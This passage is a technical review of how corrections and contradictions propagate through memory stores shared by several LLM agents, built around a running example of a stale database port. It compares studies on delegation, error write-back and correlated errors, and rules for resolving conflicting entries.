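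The same thing could happen with the port. An agent that read entry 12 at nine o'clock has 5432 in its context. If entry 47 arrives at ten, the agent will go on using the wrong port unless it searches again or software alerts it. Making the correction easier to retrieve won't help an agent that doesn't search again.

Agents can reread a store regularly if their instructions tell them to. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of two or four coding agents a shared, append-only log. An agent that found a defect in a shared result described it in a new entry, and the correction followed separately. The instructions told agents to read the log before starting a new subproblem and again before submitting their work, and each reading showed only new entries.

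In 80.3% of 720 agent runs, the agent imported a revised version of a file it had already imported. This is good evidence that revisions reach agents that used an earlier version. But 80.3% is not the share of corrections that reached them, because a revision may be an improvement rather than a correction, and a run counted if the agent imported even one revised file.

Sharing can also spread defects. On ten long terminal tasks, groups of four agents were three to four points less accurate than groups of two. Mao and colleagues suggest that agents had more trouble combining components written by others, and that a defect in one shared result could affect several submissions. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, so the difference is weak evidence by itself, but the explanation is plausible. If one agent puts port 5432 in a shared configuration file, every agent that imports the file gets the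 error, even if it never reads entry 12.

### When different agents read the two claims

Even agents that look at the right time may each see only half of a contradiction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested this with 11 legal review tasks, in which agents search a company's documents and write a report on possible problems. They changed a number in some places but not others, so that two documents might give different figures for the same revenue. They planted 73 such conflicts and counted how many the reports flagged.

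GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did the tasks under three policies with similar budgets. Without delegation, one agent read the documents and wrote the report. With optional delegation, a lead agent could read the documents itself and assign work to other agents, called workers. With compulsory delegation, each worker read an assigned part of the documents, and the lead had to write the report without opening any of the documents.

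Each model ran every task twice under each policy, which gives 438 observations per policy:

| Delegation | Agents read both claims | Lead had both claims | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Compulsory | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Systems with compulsory delegation found the most evidence but detected the fewest conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when workers reported to the lead. In 301 cases, the workers had together read both claims, but their reports included both in only 106 (35.2%). A worker who sees one ordinary revenue figure has no reason to mention it, because it looks suspicious only next to the conflicting figure.

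Zhang and colleagues then grouped the 301 cases by who had read the claims and compared each group with the single agent's results on the same conflicts.

| Who read the two claims under compulsory delegation | Cases | Flagged with compulsory delegation | Flagged by a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

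The comparison slightly favours delegation, because the researchers selected cases in which the workers had found both claims, whereas the single agent may have missed one. Even so, the single agent flagged nearly twice as many split claims.

When the two claims were split between workers, the workers left out at least one in 73.2% of cases, compared with 50.5% when one worker had read both. When both claims reached the lead, its reports flagged 72.2% of conflicts if one worker had supplied both claims, but only 17.1% if they came from separate contributors. The 17.1% figure rests on about 35 cases, so it is imprecise. A worker who supplied both claims may also have pointed out that they disagree, which would make the conflict much easier for the lead to flag.

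The three models didn't respond to delegation in the same way:

| Model | None | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.8% | 23.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17.1% | 19.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15.8% | 30.1% | 17.8% |

These figures are the shares of conflicts flagged. Haiku's share was slightly higher with compulsory delegation than with none, so the overall fall comes from the two GPT models. That fall is from 71 flagged conflicts to 58, across only 11 tasks. The loss between workers and lead is the more reliable finding because it is much larger and appears in all three models.

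Every model did best when delegation was optional, but delegating may not be the reason. The GPT leads created workers in 19 of 44 runs, and for each GPT model the workers' reports contained both claims in one of 146 cases. The leads found nearly all the evidence themselves. Haiku used workers in every run and gained the most. The more cautious lesson, which Zhang and colleagues also draw, is to let agents read overlapping material and let the lead check the sources. The compulsory policy changed several things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of keeping the lead away from the documents.

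This was a test of document review, not of a persistent store. The workers' findings went into one report, and no later agent searched them. Neither number was marked as a correction, and the task was to flag the disagreement rather than settle it. A store might do better because a later search could return both claims together. But it could also lack the same information if workers saved only their summaries and those summaries omitted a number needed for the comparison.

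### When an agent writes the error back

An agent that has used port 5432 may record it again in a status report or a summary of its work. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, studied this process in 15-turn conversations between a simulated user and an assistant with a memory. At the third turn, they replaced the assistant's reply with one containing an error, then tracked the error for 12 more turns. They kept only the cases in which the memory program had stored the error, 125 for Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B.

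The error spread both through the stored memory and through the conversation, since the user might ask a follow-up question that assumed it was true. One turn later, the share of ordinary replies containing the error was about 58 percentage points higher for Qwen and 64 points higher for OLMo than in matching conversations without the error. After 12 turns, the differences had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in the memory itself and in answers to direct questions about the fact, so an agent can stop mentioning port 5432 and still give that number when someone asks.

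The error gradually faded from a summary that the program kept rewriting, but it persisted in a store of separate entries, as one would expect when nothing removes old entries. Condensing notes therefore has a benefit as well as a drawback, because it can drop the error in entry 12 as well as the correction in entry 47.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage a few turns after the error. Restoring the conversation reduced the remaining effect by 27.5%, restoring the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%. Correcting the store is therefore only part of the repair if an agent has already discussed port 5432 with a user or another agent. The researchers restored the memory by replacing it with a version that had never contained the error. Entry 47 leaves entry 12 and its copies in place, so the 70.2% figure is not an estimate of what entry 47 would achieve.

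Deleting entry 12 wouldn't undo its effects either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe error reproduction, in which an agent follows a faulty rule, saves a record of what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. For example, an agent might read entry 12 and write a deployment script that uses port 5432. If someone then deleted entry 12, a record of the script would remain, and another agent summarising past deployments could write that staging uses port 5432. This new entry would have a later date than the correction and look like a separate observation.

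The evidence for this full cycle is still indirect. Wang and colleagues found that earlier rules were associated with later ones, which fits their account but could also happen if the same model keeps making the same mistake. The first half of the cycle has better support. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that errors in retrieved records influenced new runs of a driving agent, whose own records could then pass the errors on.

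### One agent and five agents

A calculation shows how failures on this path combine. Suppose the retriever returns entry 47 in 80% of readings, and the model then chooses 5610 in 88% of those. Assume also that an agent without the correction always answers 5432. The chance that one agent is right is:

0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704

These numbers are all assumptions. The first is within the range of retrieval results that Yuan and colleagues measured, and the second is close to Qwen3-14B's score when an old statement was in its context. The agent is wrong in about 30% of readings, even though each step looks fairly reliable.

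Suppose five agents each need the port. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.704⁵, or about 17%. If they always err together, all five are right whenever one is, which is about 70% of the time.

Agents built on one model will usually lie between these extremes. They share a trained preference for 5432 and respond similarly to an entry's wording and position. They may also share a retriever, which returns the same entries to every agent that sends the same question. But their questions can differ, their contexts contain different earlier work, and the software may sample tokens at random. If all five agents share the retrieval result but choose independently, the chance that all are right is 0.80 × 0.88⁵, or about 42%.

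| How the errors are related | All five right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 0.2% |
| Same retrieval result, independent choices | 42% | 20% |
| Always together | 70% | 30% |

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a simple way to fill in the range. With probability ρ, all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent. If p is one agent's chance of being right, then:

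P(all five right) = ρ · p + (1 − ρ) · p⁵

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors, which researchers have measured on other tasks. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between runs of the same model on forecasting questions and 0.396 between different models. With p at 0.704, these values give about 53% and 38%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same small model on rough numerical estimates, which would give 65%. None of these correlations comes from a memory test, so they show how widely ρ can vary but not what it would be for agents with a shared store.

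*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows mathematically that adding agents or varying their prompts doesn't remove the errors they have in common. Using different models helps only to a degree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributes most of the shared errors in its tests to cases that are hard for every copy of the model. Entry 47 is such a case, because its wording is vague whichever model reads it.

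When five agents must all use the right port for a deployment to work, shared errors make success more likely but failure harder to notice. With independent errors, the agents disagree in about 82% of cases, which might lead someone to check. With fully shared errors, they never disagree, and in 30% of cases all five use the wrong port, 5432. If each agent then writes its answer back, the store gains five more wrong entries.

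### The links that remain untested

Researchers have tested some basic functions of a store shared by several agents. Margalit and colleagues measured how soon other authorised agents could see a new fact in a working store, and found that it spread correctly in every case they measured. They could also trace each entry to its source. The coordination experiment and the coding study show when agents look at a store again. None of these tests measured whether an agent that found both an error and its correction used the correction.

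*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes almost exactly this case. One agent reads the official document and records a new approval policy, while another relies on an outdated note and records the old policy. Zhou and colleagues say that none of the benchmarks they review isolates the problem of deciding which facts to trust when several agents' facts are incompatible.

Several links have therefore not been tested directly in a shared store. Patel's agent condensed its own notes, so the results don't show how often an agent would drop a correction written by someone else. Qin and Lu retrieved from the history of one user or one simulated household, so their tests didn't include several agents' copies of an error competing for places in the results. Xiao and colleagues followed an error through one assistant's memory, and nobody has measured how often a second agent restores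 an error after a third has corrected it. Removing the error everywhere is also an open problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds little work that guarantees a deletion will reach everyone who shares the stored information.

No one has followed a single correction through all these steps either, so the calculation above had to take its numbers from elsewhere. Multiplying 80% by 88% assumes that the model handles a retrieved correction as well as Qwen3-14B did when its prompt explained which statements were newer. Entry 47 comes with no such explanation. The vague wording that makes it hard to retrieve may also make it easier for the model to ignore, in which case the true figure for one agent would be below 70%.

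## Rules for settling the contradiction before or while the model answers

The simplest way to choose a port is to use the entry written last. Several memory programs work this way, and for entries 12 and 47 alone the rule correctly gives 5610. But it depends on assumptions that can easily fail in an ordinary store.

### Why the newest entry should win

The argument has four premises:

1. Both entries concern the same fact.
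2. Agents wrote the entries in the same order as the events they describe.
3. The later writer knew at least as much about the fact as the earlier one.
4. The later entry is a new claim rather than a repetition of an old one.

If all four premises hold, the later entry is at least as good a guide to the current value as the earlier one, and a better guide if something has changed or been learned in between. Updates rely mainly on the second premise and corrections on the third. Nothing happened to the database between entries 12 and 47, so the later date matters only as evidence that the second writer had learned something.

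The first premise fails if an agent working on the production database writes "The database listens on port 5433" on 5 April. That entry is newer than the correction but concerns a different database. The second premise fails for entry 52, which an agent wrote on 4 April about a move on 1 May. An entry can also be dated later than the fact it records, as when an agent imports old meeting notes and the store gives them the date of the import.

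For the third premise, suppose an agent without server access reads an outdated setup guide on 6 April and records that staging uses port 5432. This is a new claim about the right database, but the agent knew less than the writer of the correction.

The fourth premise fails for entry 58, because its date shows only when an agent copied entry 12. Entry 58 is the newest entry, so the rule returns 5432. In a shared store, this premise may well fail more often than the others, because agents routinely summarise old notes.

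FactConsolidation satisfies the last three premises by design, so high scores there are no evidence that the rule suits a real store.

### When to apply a rule

A model can apply the rule for settling a contradiction while it answers, though instructions to prefer newer entries often fail with small models. A program can instead apply the rule to the retrieved entries before the model answers. A third option is to apply it when an entry arrives, so that later reads return only the chosen value.

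An agent that chooses between contradictory entries when it answers can take the question into account. A question about a backup in March may need a different entry from one about today's port. But every agent has to make the choice again, and they may choose differently. Choosing when an entry arrives gives all agents the same value, but if the choice is wrong, they all get the wrong value.

*TOKI* (2026) describes a compromise in which the program logs a model's decision about a contradiction and reuses it whenever the same contradiction comes up. This keeps the answer from changing between readings, but if the decision was wrong, the program repeats the error.

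If several machines hold copies of a shared store, a rule based on order of arrival can leave the copies with different ports, because one copy may receive entry 47 before entry 58 while another receives them the other way round. *StateFuse* (2026) avoids this by processing the complete set of entries in a fixed order. It first leaves out retracted claims, then lists any remaining incompatible values as a conflict.

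Software can also settle contradictions in the time between tasks, as the background process in *MindMemOS* does. When it is unclear which entry came first, or whether two entries concern the same thing, the process favors linking or updating them over archiving one. Agents that search before the process runs will still find both values.

### A newest-wins program

The program itself is short:

```
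resolve(question, entries):
    groups = group the entries by the fact they describe
    group = the group that matches the question
    if there is no such group: return "no answer"
    sort the group from oldest to newest
    return the value in the last entry
```

Software can easily sort the entries, but grouping them is difficult because the program has to recognise that "the port" in entry 47 means the staging database's port.

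Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested how much such a program helps on FactConsolidation in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*. GPT-4o-mini received the same ten statements from BM25 in each of three set-ups. In the first, it answered directly. In the other two, it listed every statement that matched the question without choosing between them, and then either the model or a few lines of code picked the newest. The table shows accuracy on questions that need a single fact.

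| Set-up | 455 facts | 2,310 facts | 4,580 facts | 18,332 facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63% | 70% | 75% | 61% | 67.2% |
| Model lists matches, model picks | 70% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 76.0% |
| Model lists matches, code picks | 71% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 78.0% |

Letting code make the final choice added only 2.0 points on average and nothing on the longest list. Most of the gain came with listing the matching statements first, but the direct set-up also used a different prompt and more random sampling, which may explain part of that gain. These results support a weaker conclusion than the title of the paper's first version, *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*.

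Code still has some advantage when there is a choice to make. In the 205 cases where the model had listed at least two statements, code was right 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%. Code also makes the same choice every time, and a developer can test it separately.

The program did not help on LongMemEval, where dates replaced serial numbers. It correctly answered 26 of 45 questions about changed facts, while the direct method answered 29, a difference that could be chance. The program missed five questions that the direct method got right. Three needed a yes-or-no answer, one asked for the previous value, and one required combining values over a period. A program that always returns the latest value can't answer questions like the last two, however well it groups the entries.

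### Where grouping fails

Reddy and Challaram read about 30 wrong answers from the FactConsolidation runs. In roughly a quarter of them, the program had confused one subject with another, and in another quarter it had failed to match two descriptions of the same relation. In about a tenth, the current statement was not among the ten retrieved.

A simple threshold can make both kinds of grouping error on the port example. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, label each entry with a subject and an attribute, and treat two labels as the same fact if they share enough words. The measure is the Jaccard index:

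J = (words the labels share) / (distinct words in the two labels together)

Labels with J of at least 0.60 go into one group. For example, "staging database listening port" and "production database listening port" share three of their five distinct words, so J is exactly 0.60 and the program would compare the staging port with the production port. If entry 47, which corrects the staging port, has only the label "port", it shares one of four distinct words with the staging label. J is then 0.25, so the program would leave the correction out of the comparison.

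Qin and Lu found the second error on a larger scale. On the shortest FactConsolidation list, their model sorted 239 distinct facts into 346 groups, so some old values remained current under a different name. They added a second check, in which a model compares pairs of labels with similar embeddings, without their values, and decides whether the two labels mean the same thing. This reduced the groups to 307 and stale answers from 9.4% to 4.7%.

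### When the official answer breaks the rule

FactConsolidation's statements follow fixed templates, so grouping them doesn't require a language model. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that uses 35 sentence patterns and no machine learning. It keeps only the last value of each fact and follows up to six links for questions that need a chain of facts. They developed it on the shortest list, then ran it unchanged on the other three.

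The program answered 642 of the 800 questions correctly (80.25%). It got 94.0% of the single-fact questions and 66.5% of the chained questions right. On the three lists not used for development, it scored 74.5%.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then sorted the 158 failures. In 78, the newest statements did lead to the official answer, but the program followed another path or gave no answer. In 13, the program needed a sentence that none of its patterns matched. In the other 67, every path to the official answer uses a statement that a later one has replaced.

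One of these questions asks for the capital of the country where the footballer Rogério Ceni's sport originated. The list falsely gives that country as India. Statement 158 gives India's capital as New Delhi, and statement 341 gives it as Grosseto. Under the rule in the prompt, the answer is Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi. This is probably because the lists combine false facts invented for separate questions, so a change made for one question can overwrite a fact that another depends on.

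These questions limit the score that a system can achieve by following the instructions. Thirty-four of the 67 are among the 100 chained questions on the longest list, so a system that applied the rule perfectly would score about 66% there. Removing those 34 questions would raise GPT-5-mini's published score on that set from 28% to at most 42%. It would also raise the 41% that Reddy and Challaram reached with GPT-4o, by applying their program after each step of the chain, to at most 62%.

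The adjustment raises the lowest scores only slightly. No system in the benchmark's first main comparison scored above 7% on these questions, and seven correct answers out of 66 is only 11%.

Obeying the rule is also not the main reason models lose marks on the 67 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the official answer to 84.7% of the questions that the program solved, but to only 7 of the 67 (10.4%). It gave the program's answer to 17 of the 67 and something else to the other 43. Marking the 67 against the program's answers instead would raise its total from 600 to about 610 out of 800.

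Many of the 67 questions are simply hard. On the longest list, Gemini solved only 4 of the 36 chained questions that the program had solved and 1 of the 34 with unreachable answers.

More importantly, the audit shows that most of the single-fact questions require only finding the right statements and taking the last one, although the task is presented as a test of selective forgetting. A program that keeps only the last value of each fact scored 88% on single-fact questions from the longest list, while the best system in the first main comparison scored 60%. The program isn't a better memory system, since it works only on sentences that match its patterns. But its result means that a high score is no evidence that a system can judge which source to trust, and a low score may come from poor retrieval or grouping.

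Retrieval explains only some of the low scores. Pakhomov and Nijkamp approximately rebuilt the benchmark's BM25 agent and found that, for 496 questions, it had retrieved every statement the program used. It answered only 262 of those correctly.

The swapped-statement test results are not in doubt, because the audit found no unreachable answers among the single-fact questions on the shortest list.

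### Keeping replaced values and their status

A store that overwrites 5432 with 5610 can't return to the old value if the correction turns out to be wrong. Qin and Lu's memory program instead keeps every value and records its status. When an entry arrives, a model compares it with the current value of the same fact and chooses one of six operations:

| Operation | What happens to the values |
|---|---|
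| Accept | The new value becomes current, and the old one is marked as replaced |
| Reject | The new value becomes current, and the old one is marked as wrong |
| Contest | The old value stays current for now, with the new one listed as an alternative |
| Resolve | One of the competing values becomes current, and the others are marked as wrong |
| Revoke | The current value is withdrawn, and the one before it becomes current again |
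| No change | The entry only adds support |

The model should choose accept for an update and reject for a correction. Entry 47 opens with "Correction", so the model should choose reject, which makes 5610 current and marks 5432 as wrong. An agent investigating the failed backup in March could then see that 5432 was never the port. If entry 47 later turned out to be the mistake, revoking it would restore 5432.

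Entry 58 remains a problem. The model compares it with the current value, 5610, and could either accept it as an update, which would make 5432 current again, or contest it, which would leave 5610 in place with a warning. The program has a record that another agent found 5432 to be wrong, but the design doesn't check new values against that record. Qin and Lu also acknowledge that the model doesn't consider how authoritative a source is.

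They tested the program in their simulated household, with 140 cases per test and Qwen3-4B as the model.

| Test | Program that keeps statuses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Current location after eight moves | 100% | 25.0% with retrieved entries sorted by similarity |
| Original location after a retracted error | 100% | 0% with the same program set to overwrite |
| Location after a later check settles an open conflict | 97.9% | 57.1% with a raw store, 39.3% with Graphiti |

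The program doesn't have to reconstruct the order of the moves, because it processes each one as it arrives. Much of its lead in the first test comes from having that order. When Qin and Lu numbered the raw entries by order of arrival, accuracy after eight moves rose from 25.0% to 64.3%. On single-fact questions from FactConsolidation, a plain store with numbered statements reached 90–94%, about the same as their program. The program still led clearly on chained questions from the shortest list, 41% to 14%.

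The 0% in the second test follows almost directly from the design. The original location appeared in only one entry, so a store that overwrote it could not restore it. A plain store that never deletes anything recovered it in at least 92% of cases.

The third test is the most informative of the three. Two reports gave different locations for an object, with no sign of which was newer or more reliable. After eight unrelated events, a check settled where the object was. Before the check, the program flagged the conflict in every case, and the model reading the raw store noticed it in 96.4% of cases. After the check, the model often failed to use the result, unlike the program.

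Graphiti, an open-source program that stores facts with the period in which each one holds, kept both reports as valid in only 10.7% of cases, so it usually removed the conflict before anything had settled which report was right. Graphiti may have been at a disadvantage because it had to use the 4-billion-parameter model to extract facts. When a 35-billion-parameter model extracted them instead, Graphiti's accuracy on single-fact questions from the shortest FactConsolidation list rose from 15% to 77%. Qin and Lu didn't repeat the conflict test with the larger model.

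Qin and Lu built both the program and these household tests, which describe every move in the same sentence pattern and name the object. The program did worse on real conversational phrasing. On 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, answering from the stored current values was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for retrieving the original messages. Using the stored values also produced more stale answers (33.3% against 24.1%).

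Using a larger model to extract facts raised accuracy to 61.5%, still below plain retrieval. The program had sorted 20,141 facts into 18,050 groups, so most old values ended up in different groups from their replacements. When Qin and Lu made it merge groups more readily, stale answers fell from 20.4% to 13.0%, but wrong merges lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

A simpler method reduced stale answers further. A model checked pairs of similar retrieved messages, and if two gave different values for the same thing, the program dropped the earlier one. Stale answers fell from 24.1% to 9.3%, while accuracy dropped from 69.2% to 65.4%. But on all 500 LongMemEval questions, the method lowered overall accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%. Some questions, such as how many films someone has watched, need every mention, and the program had dropped earlier ones as outdated.

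### Checking sources before accepting a value

None of these methods checks where the number in an entry came from. Cui and colleagues' program accepts a new value only if the entry cites a passage in its source and that passage contains every word of the value in the same order. The program then uses the newest accepted value.

In the test, the program accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 altered ones. The alterations inserted a negation, changed the word order or substituted words from elsewhere, which are the errors the rule is designed to catch. The perfect score shows that the check works on these errors, but it is little evidence that the check would catch other kinds.

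For the port, the check would stop an agent from recording 5432 as an unsourced guess. It would also reject 5432 if the entry cited server output that showed 5610. But entry 58 would pass because it can cite entry 12, which contains "5432". It could even pass by citing a sentence such as "Port 5432 was an error", since the check only looks for the value's words in the source. Cui and colleagues say their rule for choosing between versions doesn't establish which value is true. Accepting only sources from outside the store, such as a configuration file, would keep out entry 58 and other copies.

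*Memanto* (2026) describes a program that lets the agent writing a new entry decide how to handle a contradiction. If the new entry seems to contradict an existing one, the program shows the agent both before saving anything. The agent can then replace the old entry, keep it, or save both with a flag for a person to review. This would help with entry 58, whose writer would learn of the correction before repeating the error. But the program looks for contradictions by similarity of meaning, so the vague wording of entry 47 could again prevent it from being found.

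### Letting the stronger evidence win

Zhou and colleagues put the quality of the evidence before the date. In the part of their system that tracks software projects, each claim receives a score:

score = weight of the evidence type + 40 if the claim is linked to a code commit

Changes to code and urgent fixes have the highest weights, followed by configuration files and observations of running software. Human notes rank lower, and observations already marked as outdated rank lowest. A new claim replaces the current one if its score is higher. If its score is lower, the system keeps it as a contested claim. If the scores are equal, the system compares dates, and a model decides if the dates don't settle it.

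This is the only rule here that handles entry 58 without relying on whoever wrote that entry. If the agent that wrote the correction in entry 47 had recorded a check of the running server, the correction would outrank any summary, even a more recent one. The system also groups claims by environment, so it would keep the staging and production ports separate if the entries say which environment they describe.

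The ranking can fail in the other direction. Suppose developers commit port 5700 to the code on 4 April to prepare for the move on 1 May. The commit outranks the observation that the server is using 5610, and agents start using 5700 almost four weeks early. A genuine update can also lose to an old value with better evidence if only a colleague's note supports the update.

Zhou and colleagues tested their system on 75 questions from ConflictBank, a benchmark of contradictory sources, after replacing the sources' names with neutral labels. It answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single agent that read all the evidence and 61% for the best method of combining several agents' answers. The scoring formula belongs to the software-tracking part of the system, so this result doesn't show that the formula ranks evidence well.

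### Weakening the old entry

A rule can also favour the newer entry without removing the older one. In Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, each entry has a strength, and entries that become too weak disappear. When a new entry contradicts an old one, the program multiplies the old entry's strength by

exp(−ρ · min(gap / W, 1))

where "gap" is the time between the two entries, W is a fixed period, and ρ controls the size of the effect. With ρ set to 1 and W to 30 days, which are illustrative values, entry 47 cuts the strength of entry 12 to 37%, because it came 30 days later. Entry 58 came only seven days after entry 47 and cuts its strength to 79%. If other changes in strength are ignored, the error is ahead again, but the correction is still close behind.

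The program also strengthens an entry each time an agent uses it, so an error that many agents rely on fades more slowly. And it depends on a model to recognise how two entries are related. In tests with 4,075 planted conflicts, it chose the right treatment for 87.1% of updates but only 66.2% of contradictions.

### How the rules compare

The last column of the table gives the port that each rule would return on 10 April if the program had grouped all the entries correctly and excluded the planned move to 5700.

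| Rule | Contradictions it suits | Typical error | Port on 10 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest entry wins | Updates that arrive in order | Accepts late copies and late reports of old facts | 5432 |
| Newest entry with a supporting source wins | Updates, where agents may misquote or guess | Accepts a faithful copy of an error | 5432, if entry 58 may cite entry 12 |
| New entry weakens the old one | Gradual changes, such as preferences | Favours late copies and errors that agents use often | 5432, by a small margin |
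| Every value keeps a status | Updates, retracted errors and open disagreements | Chooses the wrong operation for a new entry | 5432, or 5610 with a warning |
| Writer decides on arrival | Cases the writer can check | Misses contradictions between entries with different wording | 5610, if the writer accepts the correction |
| Strongest evidence wins | Corrections with better evidence than the error | Rejects a true update with weaker evidence | 5610, if entry 47 records a check of the server |

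Only two of these rules can leave a disagreement open. One keeps a status for every value, and the other lets the writer save both entries with a flag. The rest nearly always make one value current, the fault that Yang and colleagues found in simple selection rules on TANGLE. None of the rules resolves an apparent contradiction, such as one port number inside a container and another outside it, unless the grouping treats the two values as separate facts.

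Tao and colleagues likewise found that none of the six memory programs they tested was best on every kind of conflict. A store could use different rules for different facts. The newest entry is a reasonable choice for a ticket's status if only the ticketing system writes it. For a port number that any agent can write down from memory, the store needs to record how each writer got the number, because neither the date nor the text of entry 58 shows that its writer copied the number.
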